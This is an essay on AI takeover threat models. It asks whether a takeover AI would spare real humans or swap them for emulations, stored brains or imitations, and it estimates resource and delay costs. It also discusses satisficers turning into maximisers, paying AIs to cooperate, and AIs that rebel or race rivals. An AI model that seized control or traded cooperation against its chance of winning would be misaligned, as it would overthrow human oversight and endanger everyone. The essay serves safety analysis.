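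The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong made the argument more formally in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). His satisficer values paperclips and is content when its expected number reaches nine. If it can rewrite itself, becoming a maximiser is an easy way to reach that target, because a maximiser's expected number of paperclips is never lower than a satisficer's and is often higher.

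A reader gave an example in which a satisficer has to become a maximiser to meet its target. Sally enters a game show with a target of nine paperclips. A coin toss decides whether she gets eight paperclips or goes on to the next round, where the host offers her nine and, if she refuses, ten. If she stays a satisficer, she will accept the nine, so before the toss she expects 8.5, which is below her target. If she becomes a maximiser, she will wait for the ten, so she expects 9, which meets it.

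One reader proposed building the satisfaction into the preference itself, so that an outcome is worth 1 if it reaches the target and 0 otherwise. An agent that maximises this has no reason to start wanting more paperclips. Armstrong agreed, but replied that such an agent is already a maximiser with a bounded preference. Another reader pointed out that a satisficer with several acceptable options needs some way to choose between them, and Armstrong didn't specify one. Building a maximiser may be acceptable to it, but so may leaving things as they are. Armstrong's argument therefore shows that satisficing is an unreliable protection, but not that every satisficer will abandon it.

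It also doesn't show that satiable preferences are unstable. The AI in the worked example is a maximiser throughout. Its preference about humans levels off, and building a successor that always wanted more humans would take resources away from its other goals. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reports Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill's view that one bounded preference about resources is plausibly stable in Yudkowsky's sense.

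Yudkowsky also argues from what training is likely to produce. He thinks a preference that covers everything in an AI's picture of the world is simpler than one with added limits on space, time and effort. If training gives an AI a hundred different preferences, he expects that at least one of them will always benefit from a little more energy, which is enough to make the AI want all of the Sun's light. This is a good reason to expect an AI to have some goal that never levels off, but its preference about humans could still level off. The worked example already gives the AI linear goals about everything else.

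Some evidence suggests that limits are hard to teach. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested language models on long tasks with limited goals. Some of these goals were based on homeostasis, the way a body keeps quantities such as temperature within a healthy range, so too much was as harmful as too little. Even so, the models slipped into behaving like runaway optimisers. The tests used simple text scenarios, and it is unclear whether the models were aiming for more or had lost track of the task. Still, a model can describe a limit correctly and then fail to act on it.

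The research project SatisfIA tries to avoid maximising by designing agents that aim for an exact expected result. If a shop sells apples in packs of three, such an agent could get an average of four apples by buying one pack with a probability of two thirds and two packs with a probability of one third. A satisficer that wanted at least four apples might buy every pack in the shop.

Hitting the right average isn't enough to make an agent safe. SatisfIA's researchers warn that an agent with a target for the world's average temperature could choose at random between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, so they add safety rules for choosing among the plans that hit the target. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) extends the method to several measures at once without combining them into a single score. But the SatisfIA project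 assumes that programmers write the decision procedure by hand, so it gives little reassurance about an AI whose decision procedure comes from training.

### Satisfying today's AIs cheaply

Some researchers want to make AI systems safer before any takeover by giving them preferences that level off. Dhoot and colleagues trained language models to value each further dollar less than the last, using the formula −e^(−0.01*x*) for *x* dollars. A model that follows this formula prefers a guaranteed $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing, because the gamble is worth only about $38 to it. It still prefers a 75 percent chance of $600 to a guaranteed $5. The researchers hope that developers could afford to pay such an AI to cooperate even if its goals were bad, since it would gain little more from owning the world than from the payment.

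The researchers told the models that this attitude was part of their character, instead of training them on worked answers. When they changed the form of the questions, their best versions of two Qwen models made the intended choice 90 and 95 percent of the time on average, compared with 46 to 57 percent for models trained on worked answers. On two Gemma models, the worked answers did as well or better. These results come from choices in hypothetical gambles, and a powerful AI might choose differently with real resources.

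In *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research argues that developers should consider satisfying preferences an AI already has, even ones they never intended it to have, when doing so takes few resources and they haven't caught the AI behaving dangerously. He compares these preferences to hunger. A good person can get hungry, but most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat.

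Developers would find the right reward by offering the AI a choice between a certain reward and a gamble. The gamble would give it a 99 percent chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most and a 1 percent chance of a neutral outcome, such as an average reward. They would adjust the certain reward until the AI found the two options about equally attractive, then give it that reward whenever it appeared to cooperate. If the AI had no other unintended goals, it would rebel only if it thought its chance of success was higher than 99 percent times its confidence that the developers would keep giving the reward. If it were 90 percent confident, the threshold would be about 89 percent.

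Mallen tried a version of this on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which generally denied having its own preferences. In one of two trials, it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity. He thinks the biggest obstacle is finding out what AIs want, because an AI may not believe the offer or may expect developers to disapprove of its answer.

Giving an AI what it wants could also make things worse. If 90 percent of an AI's motivation comes from wants that are easy to satisfy and 10 percent from a desire for power, satisfying the easy wants could leave it driven mainly by the desire for power, although it would still risk losing what developers give it if they caught it seeking power. Mallen also doesn't expect the method to work indefinitely, because an AI vastly more powerful than humanity could still take control.

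In this proposal, the developers are the ones looking for the easiest way to satisfy the AI's preference. Mallen imagines an AI that wants a high score for its work and wants developers to calculate the change to its network that this score would produce, but doesn't care whether they use the changed network. They can do the calculation and keep using the old network. An AI that wanted its scores to shape the network in actual use wouldn't accept this, and Mallen counts that preference among those that are hard to satisfy.

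## What emulated, miniature and stored humans would cost

The worked examples above assume that an emulation uses a thousandth of the resources a real person does, but nobody knows the true figure. On today's computers, an emulated person would probably use more power than a living one. For emulations, premise 3 (that some substitutes take fewer resources than real humans) therefore depends on technology that doesn't exist yet. Smaller bodies, stored records of people's brains and simplified imitations of people would each save a different amount and leave out different things.

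### What a living person uses

A human body runs on about 100 watts. In his sunlight essay, Yudkowsky multiplies this by eight billion people to get 800 gigawatts, and says an AI that wanted to keep our biological bodies alive could do it on a fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. That fraction is less than 1/200,000.

That figure covers only the energy that bodies use, which people have to get from food. A good maize field yields about half a watt of edible energy per square metre, averaged over the year, so feeding one person takes about 200 square metres. About 40 kilowatts of sunlight fall on that land. An AI that didn't want to keep farmland could grow crops under lamps in a sealed habitat. If 2 percent of the electricity ended up as food, feeding a person would take 5 kilowatts. People now use an average of another 2.5 kilowatts each for heating, transport, industry and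 everything else. So 7.5 kilowatts per person is a reasonable guess for a modest life in a habitat. A superintelligence that could make food directly from simple chemicals might reduce this to about 1 kilowatt.

The habitat also needs building material. If each person needs 125 cubic metres of rock and metal, or over 300 tonnes, eight billion people would need 1,000 cubic kilometres, about a billionth of the Earth's volume.

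Preserving the Earth as it is would take far more energy, because its living things depend on the sunlight that falls on the whole planet. That sunlight is about 22 megawatts per person, nearly 3,000 times as much as the habitat needs. By Yudkowsky's figures, it is still only 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's output. An AI could save 99.97 percent of the energy reaching the Earth without replacing anyone, by moving everyone into habitats, and replacing them with emulations could save at most the remaining 0.03 percent.

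### Turning a brain into a program

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) uses "emulation" to mean a model that produces a brain's behaviour through the same internal causes as the brain, down to some chosen level of detail. To build one, researchers record neurons' activity in a living brain, map their connections, and use both sets of data to set the parameters of a computer model.

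Mapping a brain destroys it. Technicians preserve it with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from one slice to the next. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, the images of one human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, enough to fill about 80 million large hard drives. The largest piece of human brain imaged in this much detail is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Imaging it produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Human proofreaders had checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells when the researchers released their results.

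Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that imaging a whole human brain within ten years would take 30,000 electron microscopes. If each microscope drew 5 kilowatts, scanning one person would use as much energy as keeping that person in the habitat for about 200,000 years. An AI using today's methods would therefore save energy by scanning people only if it meant to run the emulations for a very long time.

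The AI would surely find better methods. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) describes two recent advances. One is a way to swell brain tissue to about twenty times its normal size, so that ordinary light microscopes can show the connections. The other is a Google program that reduces human proofreading about eightyfold.

A wiring map doesn't show how each neuron responds to its inputs, so researchers also want recordings from living brains. No laboratory has yet recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Even in the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, the best recordings cover about half. In humans, a probe inserted during surgery picks up at most about 100 of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues think that complete recordings of a human brain may never be possible, so anyone emulating one would have to infer how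 each neuron behaves from its shape and chemistry. Some evidence suggests this could work. In one part of the mouse brain, the size of a synapse (the junction between two neurons) reliably predicts its strength.

The most complete working brain models are of very small animals. In 2024, researchers at Berkeley published a model of all 140,000 neurons in a fruit fly's brain, wired as in a real fly. When they gave it simulated sugar signals, its neurons responded much as they do in living flies. But they had to silence most of the model to get this result, and it can't fly, learn or court a mate.

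A summary of the same survey, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), suggests that emulations of insects and small fish could arrive within a decade for low hundreds of millions of dollars. Schons guesses that the first human emulation could follow by the late 2040s for tens of billions, but says it might take 20 to 50 years longer. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also estimates a few decades, though one of the institute's scientists worked on the survey, so the two estimates may not be independent. Schons doubts that AI will speed up every step, because tissue can't be processed faster than the chemistry allows. A superintelligence would face the same limit, but it could run many laboratories at once.

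Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will probably have to combine data from many people. Emulating a particular person, with that person's memories and personality, would be harder. This is bad for real people if an AI's preference is only that humans exist, since the first generic emulation it could make could satisfy that preference.

An emulation also needs something to sense and a body to move. Experts disagree about how much of the original body must be reproduced. Some argue that hormones shape a person's temperament, and that skills such as walking are tuned to that person's limbs. Others point out that people lose limbs and organs without becoming someone else. A simple virtual body would add little computation, but an accurate model of a person's whole body chemistry could add a lot.

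### How much computation a brain needs

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain would take between 10^15 and 10^30 operations a second, where an operation is one step of arithmetic. Their range is wide because nobody knew then, or knows now, how much biological detail an emulation needs. The highest figures are for models that simulate the chemistry inside each cell.

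Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked the easier question of how much computation would be enough to do tasks as well as a brain does. One of his methods counts signals. The brain has perhaps 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each passing on a signal about once a second or less. Allowing 1 to 100 operations per signal gives a range of about 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough, with the right software, and less than 10 percent likely that the task would take more than 10^21. These figures are only a rough guide to emulation, because a machine could do all of a person's work without having any of that person's memories.

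Researchers have since run models with about as many neurons as a human brain. A model of the cerebellum, the part of the brain that helps coordinate movement, had 68 billion neurons and ran 578 times slower than real time on a Japanese supercomputer. A team at Fudan University in China then modelled all 86 billion neurons of the brain on 14,012 graphics chips. Their model ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired.

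The Fudan team had no wiring map, so they estimated the connections from scans of one author's brain that showed no detail smaller than 3 millimetres across. They gave each neuron an average of about 600 connections, which Schons says is five to ten times too few. Their work is good evidence that computers can run a network of this size, but very little evidence about whether the network would think.

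Schons estimates that a model of 86 billion very simple neurons running on newer chips would take about 10^19 operations a second, 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and 20,000 chips. This is 10,000 times the computation Carlsmith thought was probably enough. Part of the gap arises because most of these models update every neuron and synapse about 10,000 times a second, even when nothing has happened. A program that calculated only when a neuron fired could need hundreds of times fewer operations.

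Simulating neurons more realistically would raise the number again. The simplest common model of a neuron takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, and a model that follows the electric currents through the cell's membrane can take more than a thousand. Zanichelli and colleagues based their own hardware estimates on two models, and even the more detailed one leaves out long-term changes in the synapses, so a person emulated with either could never form a new memory.

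### From hundreds of watts to milliwatts

Suppose an emulation needs 10^15 operations a second. Today's AI chips draw roughly 500 watts to do that much 16-bit arithmetic. The emulation would use five times as much power as a human body and 25 times as much as a brain, which runs on about 20 watts.

Physics allows much better. According to Landauer's principle, which Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan* (2020) applies to the brain, erasing a bit of information always takes some minimum amount of energy. The minimum is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. An ordinary computer erases bits whenever it overwrites or discards a result, so the least power it can run on is

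operations per second × bits erased per operation × *kT* ln 2

The number of bits erased per operation depends on the chip. Replacing two 16-bit numbers with a 16-bit answer erases about 16 bits, and the circuits that compute the answer erase many more. The table assumes 1,000 bits per operation.

| Operations per second | Today's chips | Landauer limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^13 | 5 watts | 0.03 milliwatts |
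| 10^15 | 500 watts | 3 milliwatts |
| 10^17 | 50 kilowatts | 0.3 watts |
| 10^19 | 5 megawatts | 30 watts |
| 10^21 | 500 megawatts | 3 kilowatts |

An emulation that needs fewer than about 2 × 10^14 operations a second would use less power than a human body, even on today's chips. Above about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a second, it would use more power than a body even on computers at the limit of efficiency. Most of the estimates fall between these two numbers, and in that range an emulation would save power only if the AI's computers were efficient enough.

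The figures for today's chips are also too low, because they cover only arithmetic. Memory and the links between chips have improved much more slowly than processing speed, so chips in a large brain model spend most of their time moving data. At about a kilowatt each, Schons's 20,000 chips would draw 20 megawatts, nearly one person's share of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If the chips in the Fudan experiment drew 300 watts each, simulating one second of brain activity took between 270 million and 500 million joules, whereas a living body uses 100 joules per second.

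A very advanced AI could go below the figures in the last column. The minimum energy falls in proportion to temperature, so a computer at 3 kelvins, about the temperature of empty space, could use a hundredth as much. A reversible computer could use even less. It avoids erasing bits by keeping enough information to run each step backwards, but it has to run slowly to save much energy.

If digital emulation turned out to be very demanding, the AI could instead copy the brain's workings in hardware that isn't digital, or keep living brains without bodies. A human brain runs on only 20 watts. Carlsmith uses this low energy use to argue against very high estimates of the computation needed to match the brain, although he doesn't think the argument is conclusive.

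### Smaller people

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) calculated how small an emulated person with a body could be. He assumed that emulating a brain takes 10^15 instructions a second and 10^15 bits of memory, and that engineers could build computers from molecule-sized mechanical parts. The whole emulation would then fit in the head of a human-shaped body 7 millimetres tall. Small limbs can move faster, so the mind would run about 260 times faster than ours to keep up with them. The emulated person would use 16 watts and would glow in air. Billions of these people could live in one high-rise building, if it had enough power and cooling.

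Hanson's tiny person would use about 1/1,600 as much energy per second of experience as a human body does. The design is well within the laws of physics, since each instruction takes about 20,000 times the energy of erasing one bit. But it would be about 8,000 times as efficient as today's chips, and nobody has built such a computer.

Miniature biological humans would save much less energy. Under Kleiber's law, energy use across mammals rises roughly in proportion to body mass to the power of three quarters. If a 70-kilogram person uses 100 watts, a 35-kilogram person would use about 59 and a 7-kilogram person about 18. But a normal human brain alone uses about 20 watts, and the organs that keep it alive would need another 10 to 20, so the smallest person with a full-sized brain would still use about a third as much energy as we do.

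The AI couldn't easily shrink the brain either. If the fibres that carry signals between neurons were much thinner than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre, random electrical noise would set off false signals. Parrots and crows fit about twice as many neurons into a gram of brain as monkeys do, so a brain could be made somewhat more compact. But a brain's energy use depends mostly on how many neurons it has, so packing them more tightly would mainly save space. To get far below 30 watts, the AI would have to leave neurons out.

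The AI also couldn't shrink living adults. It would have to breed or build smaller biological humans to replace everyone, and this would save a fairly modest amount of resources.

### Slower minds and stored ones

An emulation run at a thousandth of normal speed would use roughly a thousandth of the power, but just as much memory. If the AI only wants everyone's mind to be running, it could slow them all down and lose nothing it cares about. If it wants people to have experiences, a slowed emulation would take a thousand years to live through one year, and on an ordinary computer that year would use as much energy as it would at normal speed.

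An AI could also pause an emulation and store only its brain state. At Schons's 1 to 3 petabytes for a running model, or roughly 10^16 bits, one person would fill about 42 of today's 30-terabyte hard drives. The drives would weigh about 30 kilograms, around half as much as a person. DNA stores information far more densely. At two bits for each of its chemical letters, one person would weigh about 3 micrograms and all of humanity about 22 kilograms. A thousand backup copies of everyone would weigh about 22 tonnes.

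These figures assume that the AI knows which details of a brain matter. The raw images of a brain contain about two million times as many bits as the finished model, and an AI that wasn't sure what to discard could store them all in about 5 grams of DNA per person. Sandberg and Bostrom's highest estimate for storage was about 10^28 bits, which would take 3 tonnes of DNA, far more than the person weighs.

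The AI could also chemically fix brains and store them unscanned. A fixed brain needs no power and weighs about 1.4 kilograms, so eight billion would weigh about 11 million tonnes, roughly as much as two Great Pyramids. Fixing is the first step of a scan, so an AI in a hurry could fix the brains and scan them once microscopes improve. A genome is a far smaller record, at less than a gigabyte, but the AI could only use it to make a twin without the original person's memories.

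Stored people don't think, feel or do anything, so an AI that wanted "humans doing well" would get nothing from them unless it planned to run them later. If it only wanted to preserve the information in people's heads, storing them would be enough.

### People with most of the brain left out

The AI may not care about every part of a brain. The cerebellum contains 69 billion of our 86 billion neurons, while the cortex, which does most of what we call thinking, has 16 billion. An emulation without a cerebellum would have a fifth as many neurons. But leaving it out would probably save less than half the computation, because neurons in the cerebellum have fewer connections. In the Fudan model, they have a tenth as many as neurons in the cortex.

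The AI could save far more resources by imitating only what people do and say. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It might write convincingly in that person's style and express the same opinions. But if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make one up, because a diary contains far too little information to reconstruct the writer's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues call this kind of imitation a simulation, because it matches the person's behaviour without reproducing what caused it.

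Imitations like this already use less power than a person. A language model that performs 2 × 10^11 operations per word and produces three words a second would use about 0.3 watts on today's chips at full efficiency. Even if it used ten times that in practice, it would use a thirtieth of the power a human body does. The low-fidelity humans described in the replies to Greenblatt's notes, who praise the AI around the clock, might use even less.

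### The substitutes in order

The next table ranks the options by power use per person with mature technology. The emulation figures are based on 10^15 to 10^19 operations a second, and on mature computers that reach the Landauer limit at room temperature. The second column shows the power the options would use if built with today's hardware, though nobody can yet build most of them.

| Option | Today's hardware | Mature technology | What it leaves out |
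| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real humans on a preserved Earth | 22 megawatts | 22 megawatts | Nothing |
| Real humans in a habitat | 7.5 kilowatts | 1 kilowatt | The Earth and most other species |
| Small biological humans | No estimate | A few hundred watts | Everyone now alive |
| Emulations at normal speed | 500 watts to 20 megawatts | 3 milliwatts to 30 watts | The body, and any detail missing from the model |
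| Emulations at a thousandth of normal speed | No estimate | 3 microwatts to 30 milliwatts | Almost all of the experience a person would have in a year |
| Imitations of human behaviour | 0.3 to 3 watts | A few microwatts | Most memories, and perhaps all experience |
| Stored brain states | Almost none | Almost none | All thought and experience |

With mature technology, a real person in a habitat would use between 35 and 350,000 times as much power as an emulation at normal speed. The ratio of 1,000 in the earlier examples is within this range. If real people keep the whole Earth, the ratio rises to between 760,000 and 7.6 billion.

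The ranking of these options by energy use would probably change after a takeover. At first the AI's computers might not be much better than ours. Sheltering people would then use less energy than emulating them, and preserving their brains would use less than either. Once the AI had much better computers, running people's minds as emulations would use less energy than sheltering them. So even if an AI kept everyone alive for the first few years, it could have a reason to replace them with emulations later.

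## Is the cost of keeping real humans already negligible?

The most common reply to the cheapest-satisfier argument is that substitutes would save an AI almost no resources. In the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, and Greenblatt's later guesses fall in about the same range.

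### Where the cost comes from

Food, air and power for eight billion people take a trivial share of the resources of an AI that expects to own billions of galaxies. But keeping people alive may slow its work while it is still building the factories that will make its first ships. The ships would then leave later and reach fewer galaxies, a permanent loss called the delay cost.

Heat is one reason keeping people would slow the AI down. Factories and computers turn the energy they use into heat, which the Earth has to radiate into space. *Welfare Biology and AI* (Drescher, 2026) calculates that industry releasing 1 percent as much heat as the Earth gets from the Sun would warm the planet by about 0.7°C. That much heat is nearly 100 times humanity's present energy use, so an AI could expand a great deal before heat alone did serious harm. But if its industry doubled every month, it would reach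 that point in under seven months. It would then have to move its growth into space, stop growing for a while, or let the Earth get hotter.

Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI by something closer to a month than a year. He thinks the delay would be only hours or days if an AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful very quickly, as Soares and Yudkowsky expect. So an AI that gains power more suddenly would give up less by sparing people.

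We can convert these delays into galaxies. A ship that sets out at time *t*₀ and travels at speed *v* can eventually cover a distance of

*R* = ∫ *v*/*a*(*t*) d*t*, from *t*₀ to infinity

where *a*(*t*) is the scale of space compared with today. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) uses this formula to get 16.6 billion light years for a ship at the speed of light, close to the 16.5 billion that Ord gives. Leaving a year later removes the first year of travel, which is one light year because *a*(*t*) is now 1. Since volume grows with the cube of distance, the ship loses 3 parts in 16.5 billion of the volume it could have reached, or one part in 5.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one in 5 billion. A slower ship reaches fewer galaxies, but it loses the same fraction of them by leaving late.

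The table assumes 50 billion stars in an average galaxy.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Stars lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An hour | 0.02 trillionths | 20 million |
| Two days | 1 trillionth | 1 billion |
| A month | 15 trillionths | 15 billion |
| A year | 180 trillionths | 180 billion |
| Five and a half years | 1 billionth | 1 trillion |

Christiano's range of a trillionth to a billionth therefore matches a delay of two days to five and a half years. His guess of about a month is well within that range.

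Keeping humans alive would take very few resources by comparison. Ord estimates that the galaxies within reach contain between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. If the AI left the Sun to humanity permanently, it would lose one star, no more than it would lose by launching a fifth of a millisecond late. Burning the biosphere for fuel would also gain it very little. Soares roughly estimates that all the plants and animals on Earth would yield about as much energy as the Sun gives off in half a millisecond. That energy would be worth more to an AI that had not yet built anything in space, but Christiano still calls the gain a rounding error compared with the delay.

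Surviving humans might also build a rival superintelligence. Christiano thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to far below one in a billion using far less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter thought the AI could easily assign several superintelligent guards to each person. These guesses matter because if sparing people added even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything, the AI's expected loss would be as large as from a delay of five and a half years.

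On the other hand, the AI may not be in a rush. Ord points out that a year's wait is worthwhile if it makes the ships even one part in 5 billion faster. An AI that spent a few months improving its ships before launch could house people in the meantime, perhaps without delaying the launch further.

### Shelters and scanners

In his Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt estimates that an AI would lose less than a billionth of its resources by preserving the Earth and perhaps a trillionth by keeping people as emulations, nearly all of it through delay. He thinks leaving the Earth intact and doing more of its growing in space would delay the AI by less than three years, and probably less than one. Sheltering everyone would probably delay it by less than a month. The AI could build at full speed until it had enough industry to make the shelters, pause while it moved people in, and then resume building,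 even if that meant boiling the oceans.

The next table converts his guesses into the same units. The last row is a further possibility that he doesn't price.

| What the AI does | Delay | Share of resources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preserves the Earth | Probably under a year | Under 180 trillionths |
| Moves everyone into shelters | Probably under a month | Under 15 trillionths |
| Scans everyone and runs emulations | About two days | About 1 trillionth |
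| Lets everyone die and makes new humans later | None | One star, or at most a billionth of a trillionth |

In a discussion of the notes, Greenblatt guessed that once AIs had secured their power, keeping people physically alive would take 1 to 1,000 times the resources of emulating them. One reader thought even 1,000 times was far too low, since a stored brain needs no food for generations. Greenblatt replied that for a patient AI the later upkeep is negligible, and that the main loss comes from rounding up eight billion people before the AI's industry kills them. The AI would have to do this whether it planned to house people or scan them.

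He is right about upkeep. An emulation might use thousands of times less power than a living person, but the difference would hardly matter to a patient AI. He may even underestimate how hard emulation is. With today's methods, scanning one brain would take years and need thousands of microscopes, so an AI might be able to house everyone sooner than it could scan them. Even if it preserved the brains first and scanned them later, it would still have to reach every person.

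However, Greenblatt's range compares keeping people with copying those same people. An AI that is just as happy with new humans doesn't have to round anyone up. It could let its industry kill everybody and then, centuries later, use recorded genomes to grow new people around a spare star. A month's delay would lose the AI 15 billion times as much as that star is worth. For such an AI, replacing existing humans therefore reduces the resources needed by far more than a factor of 1,000, although the saving is still only 15 trillionths of everything the AI owns.

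The AI would also have to use more resources if it cared about other animals. One reader pointed out that an AI that cared about whales and chimpanzees as much as people would have to protect all of them and the ecosystems they depend on. Greenblatt accepted this, but thought it fairly natural for an AI to care more about what humans want.

### Sunlight and the $77 gift

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky compares an AI that won't leave the Earth its sunlight to a billionaire who won't give a stranger $77. The Earth has a radius *r* of 6,400 kilometres and is a distance *d* of 150 million kilometres from the Sun, so it receives *r*²/4*d*² of the Sun's light, or 4.5 parts in 10 billion. An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors would have to give up that share to keep the Earth lit. The $77 is the same share of the fortune of Bernard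 Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate.

An AI couldn't leave a fixed hole for the light, because the Earth moves. Drescher calculates that an empty ring would take up about 4 parts in 100,000 of the collecting surface, nearly 100,000 times Yudkowsky's figure. The ring would have to be wider than that, because the calculation treats the Sun as a point when it is over 100 times as wide as the Earth. The AI could instead use collectors that move out of the way, or close the shell completely and light the Earth with lamps. If a third of the energy it collected reached the Earth as light, the lamps would use about 1.4 billionths of the Sun's output.

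Losing sunlight would also become an issue fairly late. Drescher describes a 2013 design by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg in which machines take Mercury apart over 31 years to build the collectors. Sunlight on Earth hardly changes for the first 27. If the AI then needed ten years of the Sun's whole output to launch its ships, leaving Earth the 4.5 parts in 10 billion that reach it would delay the launch by about a seventh of a second. People would be in much more danger in the early years, from industry on the ground.

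Several readers objected to the comparison with Arnault because he does give money away. One put his donations at about $100 million, which is roughly 0.06 percent of his fortune and would pay for 1.3 million gifts of $77. A prediction that such a rich man would spare something for the less fortunate would have been correct. But he gave the money to causes he had chosen, and if he had divided it equally among everyone alive, each person would have got about a cent. According to one commenter, an earlier version of the argument used Bill Gates and included the same point about his giving.

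Yudkowsky replies that he meant only that people don't spend even a tiny part of their wealth on a goal they have no interest in, not that Arnault does no good in the world. Another reader thought the comparison unfair because humanity is asking to keep something it already has, not to be given a gift. That difference might matter to Arnault, who presumably thinks people have a right to their property, but an indifferent AI doesn't care about such rights.

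The analogy refutes the claim Yudkowsky was attacking, that a superintelligence would spare the Earth just because the solar system is big. It is a much weaker argument against Christiano, who assumes that the AI cares slightly, because Arnault could easily afford to give someone $77 if he wanted to.

### When a month is too long

A tiny share of the reachable universe is still enormous. The page *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, from the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, emphasises the galaxies that an AI would permanently lose by not using up the Earth. One reader of Greenblatt's notes agreed that the fraction was small but thought the loss still looked very large. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord takes the opposite view of humanity's own future, arguing against a desperate rush into space because what matters is the proportion of the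 reachable universe we lose each year.

Suppose an AI values humanity's survival exactly as much as one extra star. It would let people have the Sun if that were all it had to give up. But it wouldn't delay its launch by even a millisecond to save them, because the delay would lose it more than one star. It might grow some new humans later, since that would take only the one star.

Keeping someone alive would also become more expensive as the AI's industry grew. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined an AI willing to pay $1 for your survival. That might be plenty while the Earth is intact, because air and food are already there, but it wouldn't buy the place in a space habitat you'd need if the AI were taking the planet apart.

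#### Impatience

The delay figures are calculated for an AI that cares as much about a galaxy it settles in ten billion years as about one it settles tomorrow. If its interest in the future instead fades at a rate of *δ* a year, it loses about *δt* of everything it values in a short delay of *t* years. For it to lose a millionth in a month's delay, the level that Greenblatt mentions in his Redwood Research notes, *δ* only has to be 0.0012 percent. An AI with that rate is still patient, since it cares half as much about events 58,000 years away as about events today.

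Greenblatt finds AI impatience somewhat reassuring, because an impatient AI gains less from a slow takeover and has more reason to accept a deal that humans offer now. This is true of an AI that loses interest in anything more than a few years away. But an AI whose concern for the future halves every 58,000 years would lose almost nothing by spending several years on a takeover, and a month's delay would still matter 70,000 times as much to it as to a perfectly patient AI.

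Danger makes delay worse for the AI, just as impatience does. If the AI thinks it has a one-in-a-million chance each month of being destroyed before its ships leave, then waiting a month lowers its expected gain by a millionth.

#### Races between AIs

Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A delay of a few days would barely change the total resources that AIs eventually own, but it could greatly change how those resources are divided among them. Suppose two equally large rivals are each doubling their industry every month, and one stops for a month to shelter people. It ends up half the size of the other and may then lose a war. It could therefore lose everything because of a pause that would reduce a lone AI's resources by 15 trillionths.

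The essay *on eating the sun* similarly argues that competing agents would have a strong incentive to turn the Sun into machines quickly, though one of them might win, or the strongest might start to cooperate. If they cooperated, they would give up much less to spare people. If all the AIs agreed to pause together, each would lose about as small a share as a lone AI would, and one that cared slightly about humans would have enough to compensate the rest. They would need a way to check that nobody was cheating, but if they had one, they probably wouldn't be racing in the first place.

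#### Wants too small to act on

If someone who earns $50,000 a year cares about a goal enough to spend a billionth of their income on it, they would spend a two-hundredth of a cent. Nobody keeps track of wants that small, because deciding what to do about them takes more effort than they are worth. Greenblatt thinks it plausible but unlikely that an AI would neglect people for this reason.

An AI with a billionth of the reachable universe to spare could use as many copies of itself as it needed to protect people. But people need protection before the AI has those resources, while it is still building its industry on Earth. Its resources are scarcest then, and it also has the most other work to do.

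### A low price is not a reason to buy

Suppose none of these problems arises. A single patient AI has taken over, it has no rivals, and sheltering everyone would delay it by a month at most. Christiano's reply is still incomplete, because so short a delay removes a reason to get rid of people but doesn't give the AI any reason to prefer them to a substitute. A millionaire who thinks two brands of salt are identical will still buy the one that is a penny cheaper.

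To keep real people, the AI has to value them more than emulations, but only slightly. In the earlier example, an AI that gives its preference about humans a weight of a millionth would shelter people if it thought emulations were just 0.0015 percent worse. That assumes scanning causes no delay. If scanning everyone takes as long as sheltering them, almost any preference for the originals is enough.

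But then almost any preference for emulations is enough too. Christiano argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that even a tiny preference for humans to live or to die would outweigh whatever the AI gained by grabbing more resources. The same is true of a tiny preference between humans and substitutes.

Two commenters agreed that keeping people would take very few resources, but disagreed about whether an AI that was slightly kind would prefer the originals. One thought this preference would come fairly easily, because an AI that cared enough to save people's brain states would probably care enough to keep their bodies alive, especially as people would be begging it to. The other thought that leaving humans exactly as they are was a very narrow target, even for a slightly kind AI.

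### What the forecasts assume

Greenblatt estimates that an AI takeover would have about a 25 percent chance of causing human extinction and would kill half of all people on average, but his estimates have changed. In the 2023 comments he gave a 50 percent chance that the AI would kill more than 99 percent of people, and he later lowered this to about 20 percent. He describes the 2025 notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

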